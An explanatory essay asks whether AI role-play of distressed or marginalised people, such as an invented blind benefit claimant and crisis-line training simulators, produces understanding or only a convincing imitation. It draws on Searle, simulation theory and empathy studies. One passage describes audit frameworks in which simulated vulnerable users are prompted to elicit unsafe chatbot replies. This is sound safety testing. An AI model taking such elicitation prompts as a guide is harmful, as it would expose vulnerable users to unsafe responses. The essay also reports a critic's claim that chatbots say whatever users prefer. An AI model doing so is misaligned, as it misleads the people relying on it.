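# Does AI role-play of marginalised or distressed users produce understanding, or only a convincing imitation?

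## How AI models play the part of users, and what is disputed

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People mostly use them as assistants, but they can also write as somebody else. A developer or researcher describes a person and tells the model to answer in the first person, as that person would. The person described is often someone whose life is unlike those of the people who build these systems, such as a blind man, a refugee or a teenager in crisis. Companies, charities and researchers do this for several practical reasons, but they disagree about what it achieves. Some think a model that takes on such a person's point of view comes to understand that person better, while others think it only produces a convincing imitation.

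### How a language model comes to speak as someone else

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed the model a huge amount of text (books, news articles, computer code, web forum conversations) and repeatedly adjust it to predict what comes next more accurately. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

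Continuing a text well takes more than a narrow skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives two examples. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants.

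A model fresh from pre-training has no single voice because its training text comes from a vast number of writers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the model as supplying p(u | c), the probability that a speaker will say u next, given the conversation so far, c. Many different speakers could have produced the same c, so the prediction is in effect a mixture of all of them, with more weight on those who fit c well. Adding facts about the speaker to c narrows the mixture, and a long life story can narrow it to roughly one person. Such a speaker is usually called a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as whatever persists across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. Somebody who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona.

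The second stage is post-training, in which developers turn this many-voiced predictor into an assistant. They give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Paid annotators provide part of the guidance by ranking the model's answers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that these workers' positions in society therefore influence what the model learns to value. According to Marks and colleagues, the finished chatbot still predicts text, but it now predicts the lines of one particular character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe the Assistant as a model's default persona.

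A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person. It usually sits in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. A model given such a prompt is a simulated person, called a simulated user when it talks to a chatbot and a simulated patient when it talks to a clinician. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the model that plays the user receives the persona text as its system message and the whole conversation so far as context, then writes the user's next message.

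Models adopt a role to different degrees. Lu and colleagues count a reply as full role-play when the model takes on the character without mentioning that it is an AI, and as partial when it still calls itself an AI but shows some of the character's traits. The Assistant persona can also interfere with role-play. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, post-training removes some of the flexibility with which a pre-trained model adopts whatever personality the context implies.

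A persona prompt changes the text that the model works from but does not change the model itself. Once the prompt and the conversation are deleted, no trace of the character remains unless developers train a model on what the role-play produced.

### A blind man writes at night

In an invented case, a 54-year-old man who has been blind for six years writes to an AI assistant in despair at half past one in the morning, after the government has refused his claim for disability benefit. A developer who wants to know how the assistant would treat him cannot wait for such a message and should not experiment on the man who sends it, so the developer has a second model play him.

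*Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users in distress, lists what goes into its simulated users: a neutral background, the person's vulnerabilities, the source of the distress, and the symptoms at each phase as matters get worse (along with a delusion, which this man does not need). A short persona prompt on the same pattern might read:

> You are a 54-year-old man who lives alone. You lost your sight six years ago and gave up your job as a bus mechanic. You use a screen reader, which speaks the text on your phone. This morning you got a letter saying that the benefits office has turned down your disability claim. You have slept badly for weeks and you no longer answer your sister's calls. It is 1.30 a.m. and you are writing to an AI assistant. Write as this man would, in short messages. Do not give advice, and do not say that you are an AI.

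And a model might produce something like this:

> they turned me down. had to get the phone to read me the letter and it read it out like a gas bill. says i can cook a meal and get about on my own. nobody asked how many times ive burned myself. im not even angry any more just tired. dont know what im carrying on for

The prompt supplied the letter, the phone and the tiredness. The model added the burns and the official finding that he can cook because, given its training text, such a man would be likely to mention them. Some of that text came from blind people describing their own claims, some from journalists, charity workers and novelists, and some from people who were guessing. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose online writing makes up the training data never knew developers would use it. The reply does not show which of these sources most influenced a given detail.

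### What people use it for

In the simplest use, an assistant can imagine the user before it answers, without a persona prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, recommends that Claude look for the need behind a request and consider what response would be ideal "from the person's perspective". It also recommends picturing 1,000 different users who all send the same message, because a model that talks to so many people is in effect setting a policy each time it replies. The blind man's words could come from someone in immediate danger, someone who mainly wants help with an appeal, or someone who needs both. Any imagining happens before the model replies, and the man never sees a message written in his own voice.

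Developers also use simulated users to test chatbots. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, built a system called SIM-VAIL for this purpose. They created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things that a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or agreement with a harmful belief. One model played each user in three conversations with each of nine commercial chatbots, and another model scored the chatbots' replies for risk. There were 810 conversations, each of up to ten exchanges. The system prompt for the model playing the user described the user's vulnerability and aim, and instructed the model to plan messages that fitted this profile and were likely to draw an unsafe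 reply. A simulated depressed user is therefore designed partly to resemble a depressed person and partly to expose faults in the chatbot, whereas real depressed people do not write to chatbots to find their faults.

Training works similarly, except that the scores are used to adjust the chatbot. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the model playing the user gets a goal, such as having a text shortened, and instructions that include the line "You are role-playing as a human USER". The assistant has to infer the goal from the user's messages alone. After at most five exchanges, two other models, which are given the goal, grade the conversation. The training software then adjusts the assistant towards behaviour that earns higher grades, and leaves the model playing the user unchanged.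 Developers use simulated users because real ones are hard to find, because simulation is cheap and easy to scale up, and because it spares people from dealing with a half-trained system.

Charities use simulated people to let human trainees practise. The Trevor Project, an American organisation that runs crisis lines for LGBTQ youth, worked with Google staff on a simulator whose first character was Riley. The Trevor Project describes Riley as a teenager in North Carolina who feels anxious and depressed. Trainee counsellors can text with Riley at any hour, which matters because most of the service's digital volunteers work nights and weekends. According to Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*, the simulator drew on thousands of transcripts of role-plays between trainers and volunteers. Riley's way of talking therefore comes largely from adults acting as young people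 in crisis. A later product from two former Trevor Project staff offers Blake, a simulated veteran whose friend has just died and who writes that he is "not really wanting to be around anymore". In *Flight Simulators for Mental Health*, Hepburn reports that one of the founders compares talking to Blake to a pilot's hours in a flight simulator.

Finally, simulated people can stand in for real ones in research or consultation. The polling company Gallup is testing this with Simile, a firm founded by Stanford researchers. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's survey panel gave long interviews (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). These interviews and the same people's survey answers were used to build simulated respondents, which predict how people would answer new questions. They provide much more detail than a paragraph about a blind man of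 54. Gallup sees a possible use in modelling groups that are hard to reach, and promises never to present simulated answers as human ones. In practice, the two are easy to confuse. The New Statesman (2026) describes an Axios article that cited a figure on how many people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a New York company that questions AI-generated personas. Other projects are closer to testimony than to polling. Amina, for example, is a simulated refugee who answers questions about her life.

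### What the two sides disagree about

Those who think role-play can produce understanding start from how people come to understand lives unlike their own. Suppose the blind man had telephoned an advice line and reached an adviser who had never been blind. The adviser could imagine hearing a phone read out that letter, alone, after six years of managing, and work out from there what he needs, perhaps an appeal form that his screen reader can handle and somebody to ask directly whether he is thinking of ending his life. This is perspective-taking, deliberately imagining a situation from another person's point of view, and on this view it is how anyone who has not lived his life comes to understand him. They argue that a model that goes through comparable steps deserves comparable credit. Marks and colleagues give a reason to think that a model does go through such steps, since it could hardly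 predict David's lukewarm reference without representing David's ambition.

Sceptics reply that the model produces what such a man is expected to say, and that those expectations may come only from people unlike him. In Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), the Cornell researcher Angelina Wang compares simulated members of marginalised groups to a film about Black people with only white writers and actors. Audiences might still find such a film moving and believable. The real man can correct the adviser on the telephone, but a simulated man cannot correct the model's idea of him, because he consists of that idea. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents a tool that helps designers allow for differences in how people think and attend. Its makers decided that it should not speak as a neurodivergent person, partly because users may mistake an approximation for lived experience.

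The two sides disagree about what a model needs in order to write the blind claimant. If getting the burns and the flat tiredness right requires a working grasp of his situation, then the model has that grasp, at least while it is writing. If a large enough stock of things that people say about blind claimants would be sufficient, the reply is not evidence of such a grasp. Neither side has to claim that the model is blind, or that it lies when it writes "they turned me down". Anthropic's constitution separates sincere assertions from performative ones, and lines spoken in a role that a user has asked for are performative. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the simulated man is in despair. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to a character in a generated story, but much more doubtful to attribute them to the model that generates it.

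People could learn from AI role-play even if the model understood nothing. A software developer who reads the line about burns may think for the first time about how a blind man cooks. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026) proposes that language models write up software faults as stories about the disabled users who run into them, in the hope that developers will grasp why the faults matter. The Trevor Project's simulator gives trainee counsellors practice, and one of the people involved in it told KEYT that most trainees had probably never before typed out a direct question about suicide. Conversely, an assistant might work out the blind man's position quite accurately in the reasoning before its answer, where no trainee or developer would see it, and the only sign would be that he got a better reply.

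## What it means to understand another person

Whether a language model can understand the blind man whose claim failed depends partly on what "understand" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the word has no universally agreed, rigorous definition. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field remains deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write. Some of this disagreement is about how models work. The rest arises because people use "understand" to mean several things, and a model, or an adviser on the telephone, may do one of them without the others.

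### Four kinds of understanding

Explanatory understanding is a grasp of why someone feels and acts as they do. An adviser could know that the blind man no longer answers his sister's calls, and that he is having trouble with the benefits office, without seeing any connection between the two. Perhaps his sister talked him into claiming, and he can't face telling her how it is going. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding in general to be a grasp of such connections, a view they trace to Wittgenstein and several later philosophers. Somebody who grasps the connections can cope with new circumstances and work out what would have happened if things had been different. One way to test for this is to change one fact and see whether the explanation changes in the right way. If the office had refused the claim because he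 missed a deadline, he might blame himself instead of feeling disbelieved. A model that wrote the same speech about not being believed in both cases would not have grasped why he feels as he does.

Practical understanding of another person is the ability to predict what they will say or do and to respond in a way that helps them. An experienced benefits adviser may have a lot of it while knowing very little theory. Researchers can test a model for it by having the model predict how claimants will react to a refusal, or which of two replies they will find more useful, and checking how often its predictions match what real claimants do. This is the easiest kind of understanding to measure, but success does not prove much about the other kinds, because a model could predict well from a rule of thumb, such as that most people who lose a claim ask how to appeal.

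Experiential knowledge means knowing what an experience is like, rather than knowing facts about it. A blind man who has heard a synthetic voice read out a letter to him knows what that is like. His sighted adviser does not, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can find out without going through it. The usual evidence that a person has this knowledge is their history, supported by recognition from others who have had the same experience. Neither kind of evidence applies easily to a model. It has never had the experience, and blind readers might recognise its description only because it learned the words from blind writers.

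The philosopher Olivia Bailey describes a further kind of understanding in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022). She calls it humane understanding, the direct apprehension that another person's emotions are intelligible. She argues that it comes only from empathy, which she defines as emotionally charged, imaginative perspective-taking. An adviser might explain the man's exhaustion correctly and still see it only as a symptom with a cause. An adviser with humane understanding imagines the refusal with some feeling, and comes to appreciate the man's despair as a response that makes sense. Evidence of humane understanding would have to show that the adviser really did imagine the refusal this way. Kind words are weak evidence because anyone can learn them. Patient attention with nothing to gain is better evidence in a person, but less so in a chatbot, which does not get tired.

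If Bailey is right that this understanding requires emotion, a model without emotions lacks it, however good its explanations are. People may often fall short too. In *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination*, Bailey considers the objection that seeing the world through someone else's eyes often takes an imaginative change of character, which a novel may not be able to produce in its readers. The sighted adviser might face the same difficulty.

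The kind of understanding that matters depends on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) treats empathy as an umbrella term for diverse capabilities and answers its title question with "it depends". An assistant that helps the man to appeal mainly needs practical understanding. A company that consults a simulated blind man instead of real ones is relying on much more than practical understanding.

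### Plausibility and fidelity

Studies of simulated people mostly measure the plausibility or fidelity of the text a model produces, and the two are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how real a simulation seems to whoever judges it, and researchers measure it by asking judges whether a real person could have written the text. Fidelity is how closely the simulation matches data from the real people it portrays, so researchers need that data to measure it.

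Suppose a charity has a model write 200 messages from blind people who have just lost a benefit claim. The messages are full of darkness, loneliness and burned hands, and 18 of the 20 sighted caseworkers who read them find them entirely convincing. The charity then compares them with 200 messages that real blind claimants have agreed to share. Burns come up in 120 of the simulated messages but only nine of the real ones. More than half of the real messages are about paperwork, such as an appeal form that does not work with a screen reader, but only six of the simulated ones mention paperwork. The simulated messages are highly plausible but have low fidelity because they match the caseworkers' mistaken picture of blind people's lives.

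The charity rebuilds the simulation to match the real messages, and one of the new ones reads:

> Hello, me again. Your appeal form has three boxes and my phone calls all of them "button". Which button is the one where I get my money?

The role-play is now more accurate, but most of the caseworkers find it less plausible because, they say, a man in this much trouble would not make jokes.

Both measures depend on the researchers' choices. Blind judges might have rejected the first set of messages at once. The second set could mention forms as often as the real messages do and still be wrong because every simulated man makes the same joke. High fidelity is also different from understanding, since a program that reprinted the 200 real messages would match them perfectly without understanding them. Beckmann and Queloz mention an imaginary machine of this type, the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead",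 which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument that flawless performance is not understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although the story never says so. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story.

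Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, identifying them only by shape. He does not know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the symbols he hands out are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

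The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion. Strong AI here means the view that a computer with the right program really understands.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
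3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle argues that a program handles symbols by their form alone (their syntax), while understanding requires knowing what they mean (their semantics). Someone could follow rules to write "they turned me down" in a language he cannot read, without knowing that it had anything to do with a benefits letter. On this argument, a machine might say all the right things to the blind man, but that would not be enough for it to know what it was talking about.

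Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they argue that the whole system does, including the rule book, the stored symbols and his notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

Some critics think this answer overlooks the possibility that running the program creates a mind distinct from Searle's. The philosopher David Cole imagines people outside asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle. Cole argues that any understanding the program creates would belong to another mind, with its own apparent memories and beliefs, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show whether that mind understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia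 of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply, and offers video game characters and ChatGPT as familiar models of such a mind.

This reply fits role-play closely, but it may seem to give more support than it does to the idea that role-play teaches a model about other people. Any understanding in the simulated claimant's messages might belong to the character and be no more available to the assistant than Chinese is to Searle. The character would also understand only his own invented situation. A philosophical argument cannot settle whether that situation resembles those of real blind claimants.

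The behavioural reply, which Searle calls the other minds reply, is that we can judge whether other people understand Chinese only from what they say and do. It concludes that we should also credit a computer with understanding if it passes the same tests. Searle answers that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they have it. He concedes that we would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human being, but only until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

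His critics answer that our assumptions about our own species might be wrong, and that it is unfair to demand more of machines when the evidence is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if beings that truly understand behave identically to perfect imitators, natural selection could not have favoured one over the other, which makes it hard to see why humans would have evolved to understand.

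Whether the argument applies to language models is also open to dispute. Searle had in mind programs that followed scripts written by programmers, whereas a language model is a neural network that acquires its internal workings through training. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, and later Andy Clark, agreed with Searle about scripted programs but thought he was wrong about networks of this general type. Searle intended his conclusion to cover any program, but anyone who doubts that it does has a reason to examine how models get their answers, including their wrong ones.

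### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Searle assumed that the room never made a mistake. Real models do, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses their mistakes as evidence about whether they understand. Its opening example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme. A person who could give that explanation would not be expected to fail in this way. The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

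Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why exams work on people. X is the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as every possible haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each item in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if not, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short list of questions can therefore expose every human misunderstanding. Such a list is called a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the list agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but disagrees with it somewhere else. If models can do this, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of them.

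To measure how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the same concepts in three kinds of task. Where the definition had been correct, the models failed 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, their failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing, or about 27 or 28 wrong answers in every 100. For the psychological concepts, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Judging these posts is the task most similar to reading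 a distressed user's message.

A further test checked whether each model was at least self-consistent. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. The average score was 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no contradictions) to 1 (as bad as guessing), but scores varied greatly between models. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.03.

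Mancoridis and colleagues relied on examples rather than a human comparison group to show that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. Much stronger models have also replaced all the ones they tested, so the failure rates are not a guide to current systems. Despite these weaknesses, the method is useful for judging simulated people. A model might explain well that people in despair often play it down, but this explanation is poor evidence of understanding unless the model can also pick out messages that do this from a set of real ones and write a claimant who does it.

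### Evidence from inside the models

Potemkin understanding is a failure of performance, so better training could in principle remove it. Removing it would not satisfy Searle or anyone who suspects that a model only matches patterns of words. Beckmann and Queloz respond to this suspicion with findings from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a model. They argue that models can have three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before.

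- **Conceptual understanding** consists of internal representations, known as features, that connect many different descriptions of the same thing.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** links these features into facts and keeps track of how the facts change.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a mass of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

Their main example of a concept is a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The feature responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge was named, described indirectly, mentioned in another language or shown in a picture. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature helps to produce what the model writes and is not merely active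 when the bridge comes up.

One indication of principled understanding is an effect called grokking. During training, a model may mostly memorise its examples for a long time, then suddenly begin to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same point, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule.

In the blind man's case, conceptual understanding would mean that the model represents "they turned me down" and the official wording of the letter as the same event. State-of-the-world understanding would connect that event to the facts that he lives alone and has given up his job. Principled understanding would include a general pattern, perhaps that people who have worked hard to cope feel insulted when officials treat their coping as proof that they need no help. Together these would come close to explanatory understanding. Beckmann and Queloz do not study a case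 like this, and evidence about a bridge does not establish that a model has a comparable grasp of humiliation.

They also stress that the same model uses crude shortcuts alongside the more sophisticated mechanisms. That would fit the results of Mancoridis and colleagues, since a model might use one mechanism to define a concept and another to apply it. They respond to Searle's objection that symbols mean nothing to a program by citing the philosophers Mollo and Millière, who argue that training selects a model's internal states for what they do, and so gives those states the function of representing things correctly. Someone who shares Searle's view could accept all these findings and still call them facts about syntax. None of the three kinds of understanding requires the model to know what anything feels like, or to care.

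### Feeling understood and being understood

The blind man might read "that sounds exhausting after six years of managing alone" and feel that somebody has finally understood him. Whether he has been understood depends on the person or AI that wrote the reply, not on how he feels. Experiments on AI and empathy mostly measure whether people feel understood.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies about their own emotional situations. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Participants rated replies with the human label as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and less negative after reading them. Even with the human label, people who suspected that an AI had helped gave lower ratings. Because an AI wrote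 the replies under both labels, the difference came from what readers believed about the author and cannot reflect how well the author understood them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, which are the parts of empathy that people have most reason to doubt in a machine.

The wording of a reply affects how empathetic readers find it, separately from who they think wrote it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes an experiment with replies from doctors and a chatbot, in which the researchers varied both the real author and the stated one. Readers gave the chatbot's replies an average empathy score of 3.25 and the doctors' replies 2.60. They also gave higher scores to replies they believed a doctor had written, so the highest scores went to chatbot replies under a doctor's name.

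In the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose whether to receive a reply from a human or from ChatGPT, and each reply really came from the source they chose. They picked the human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard. The gap in ratings was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 when the human replies were selected for quality, including some by trained crisis responders. In the study where people described situations from their own lives, it was about a quarter of a point. All the human replies came from strangers, so the results do not show how AI compares with a friend or relative.

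People may like an AI's replies and still prefer to hear from a human. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests that human empathy leads people to expect closeness and commitment, and that words that take no effort to produce do this less well. On this account, people may rate an AI's reply lower without thinking that it has misread them, simply because they doubt that anyone will be there for them later.

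In an earlier study, *The Illusion of Empathy?* (2024), Cuadra, Wang and colleagues distinguished showing empathy from working out what somebody is going through. They prompted chatbots to display empathy towards people with 65 different identities. The chatbots could do this, but they were worse than humans at interpreting and exploring the user's experience. The models of that time are now obsolete.

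Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, regards the chatbot's warmth as a simulation of empathy. According to the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), she told an audience at Harvard that "there's no one who cares about you" on the other side of the screen. She thinks the simulation lulls users into believing that the system understands them and has their interests at heart.

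Defenders of AI empathy mostly do not dispute Véliz's view that AI has no feelings. In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues set aside whether AI can be empathic and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They argue that these expressions could relieve suffering, since a chatbot does not tire and, in their own informal tests, ChatGPT did not favour one group over another. They also warn of dangers such as manipulation and support for harmful behaviour, and they consider it dishonest to hide from users that the source is an AI. Wenger and colleagues go further and accept that AI has no emotional experience to share.

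The defence therefore gives a reason to use such systems, but not to think that they understand anyone. High ratings from recipients are evidence of plausibility. Véliz's point about care counts against humane understanding but not explanatory understanding, because a confidence trickster can work out exactly why a victim is lonely without caring at all. Her further complaint, that chatbots do not track the truth and will say whatever people prefer, does bear on explanatory understanding. Researchers could test it by giving a model a version of the blind man's case in which the office refused his claim only because a medical form was missing, and checking whether the model still tells him that nobody believed him.

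## Imagining another person's view: the case for it and its record among people

The hope that a model could come to understand a blind man by speaking as him draws on simulation theory, which holds that people often understand each other by using their own minds as models of other people's. (This simulation happens in a person's head, unlike the simulated people described earlier.) The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched the modern theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders. If the theory is right, imagining somebody's situation is an ordinary way to learn what they think and feel. Psychologists have since tested how reliable such imagining is, and the results are mostly discouraging.

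### How mental simulation is supposed to work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains the procedure with a game of chess. To predict an opponent's next move, a player pretends to have her beliefs and goals. He then uses his own decision-making to choose a move on that basis, but instead of playing it, he attributes the decision to her.

The adviser who takes the blind man's call could do the same. She imagines that she has managed alone for six years and has just been read a letter that counts her cooking against her. She lets her own mind react, perhaps with "I should never have told them I can cook", and concludes that he regrets describing himself as capable.

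According to theory-theory, the main rival account, people carry a largely unconscious theory of how minds work and apply it to particular cases. The adviser might know that people feel insulted when officials refuse them something they think they deserve. She could then infer, without imagining anything, that this man feels insulted. Understanding others this way takes a lot of stored information about psychology. Simulation takes much less, because the adviser's own mind already works the way such a theory would describe.

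This difference matters for language models, which have an enormous stock of information about people but may have no reactions of their own to lend to anyone. The encyclopedia offers a definition that makes the contrast more exact. One mental state, M*, is a simulation of another, M, if it meets two conditions:

- M* resembles M in some significant respect.
- M* comes from reusing the type of mechanism that produces M in its normal use.

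Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. Someone who pictures a yellow banana simulates her experience, because he reuses his visual system to produce something like what she sees. If he pictures the Golden Gate Bridge, he reuses the same system, but he does not simulate her experience because the result does not resemble it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Rosanna, a "super-reasoner", produces an image of a banana from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles what Lisa sees, but it is not a simulation because her visual system did not produce it.

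A language model that writes the blind man's despair looks more like Rosanna than like the man picturing a banana. To count as simulating him, it would have to write his disappointment using a mechanism that normally produces its own.

*Simulation Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's worry that, even in people, simulation collapses into theory. His example was someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows. His answer will depend on how much he knows about the physics of bridges. Similarly, a sighted adviser who pretends to be blind may simply be consulting her beliefs about blindness.

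### Thinking about the same subject

Heal came to think that the dispute rested on a mistake about what kind of claim simulation theory makes. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines someone who can disconnect her own heart and use it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. She gives it a pretend input, such as three flights of stairs, and gets an answer of 120 beats a minute. On a standard philosophical account, a person tacitly knows a theory if something inside her produces her conclusions in the same pattern in which the theory's statements would imply them. The disconnected heart meets this condition, because if its muscle stiffened, a whole group of her predictions would change together, as if she had altered one statement in a theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, a mind that someone runs "off-line" to predict other minds would count as a tacit theory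 of minds, and the two sides would have very little left to disagree about.

Heal therefore makes the narrower claim that the ability to think about thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern. To work out what a banker will conclude from a rise in rates, we work out what follows from a rise in rates. In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation* (2009), she calls this co-cognition and treats it as a claim about a person's abilities that does not depend on discoveries about the brain. She is replying to theory-theorists, who assume that knowing about bank rates does not help anyone deal with another person's thoughts about them.

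Co-cognition does not require shared feeling. To predict what the blind man will make of the appeal form, the adviser can think about the form itself. His phone will read all three boxes aloud as "button", so he will not know which one to press, and if he presses the wrong one he may miss the deadline. She can foresee this without feeling tired or frightened. This version of simulation theory suits language models best, since a model can reason about forms and deadlines whether or not it feels anything.

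Imagining another person's view also has clear limits. *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (Heal, 2009) gives a central place to shared rationality, the assumption that the other person's thoughts follow sensibly from one another. That assumption helps the adviser predict what he will conclude from the letter, but it is much less help in explaining why he has stopped answering his sister's calls. The adviser must also know the subject. If she has never heard of an unlabelled button, she won't work out that he can't use the form, however hard she thinks about it.

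### Goldie, Maibom and Bloom

The philosopher Peter Goldie thought that the more ambitious project, imagining being another person, could not succeed. According to Heidi Maibom's *Imagining Being Someone Else*, he argued that we would have to represent the other person's background beliefs, moods, attitudes and other features of personality, which mostly affect people without their noticing. A proud caller seldom thinks about being proud, but his pride affects what he notices and what he can't bring himself to ask for. An adviser who keeps reminding herself that he is proud is thinking about something that he is not, but if she forgets it, she reasons from her own character. Goldie's example was Salieri's envy of Mozart. Most people know what envy is like, but they do not have Salieri's dispositions towards Mozart.

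Goldie concluded that it is better to keep an outside view and concentrate on the other person instead of on ourselves. *Who needs empathy?* (2007) replies that conversation removes the need to choose, because people can shift perspective together as they talk. The adviser doesn't have to imagine the man's pride perfectly if he can tell her when she has misjudged it.

Maibom, another philosopher, defends perspective-taking by giving it a more modest aim. In *The Space Between* (2022), she describes each of us as the centre of a web of relationships with our body, surroundings, interests and other people. Our perspective is how the world matters to us from that centre, and it leaves out much of what matters to others. To take someone else's perspective is to consider how things matter from their centre instead. The adviser may at first see the refusal as a routine case with a good chance on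 appeal. When she takes the caller's perspective, she sees it as a threat to his rent and something he will have to explain to his sister. She can do this without taking on his whole character.

Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*, recount earlier research in which people tended to explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their personalities. In a 1975 experiment, participants who took the perspective of the person they were watching explained that person's behaviour by the circumstances, as they would have explained their own. This supports Maibom's view that perspective-taking corrects a one-sided picture, but does not establish that the new explanations were right.

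The psychologist Paul Bloom, author of *Against Empathy* (2016), objects on moral grounds that empathy favours the person we happen to be empathising with at the expense of everyone else. An adviser with one free appointment might give it to the man whose night she has just imagined rather than to a claimant in greater need whose file she has not opened. In a blog post introducing *The Space Between*, Maibom notes that such critics mostly attack affective empathy, or feeling what another person feels. She accepts that the charge could extend to perspective-taking, which also makes people more favourable to the person they imagine. But she answers that people start out biased towards themselves, so taking other perspectives leaves them less biased overall.

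Even if Bloom is right, his argument has little bearing on whether imagining another person's view produces understanding, because the adviser could understand the caller perfectly and still be unfair to the next person in the queue.

Projection is a more direct threat to understanding. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) propose that people predict another person's emotions by first predicting how they themselves would feel in that situation, then adjusting for how the other person differs from them. Either step can go wrong. Calm people are often poor judges of how they would feel if they were frightened or in pain, so they adjust from the wrong starting point. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, people who had just exercised projected their own thirst onto lost hikers, and were more likely than others to think the hikers would suffer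 badly from it.

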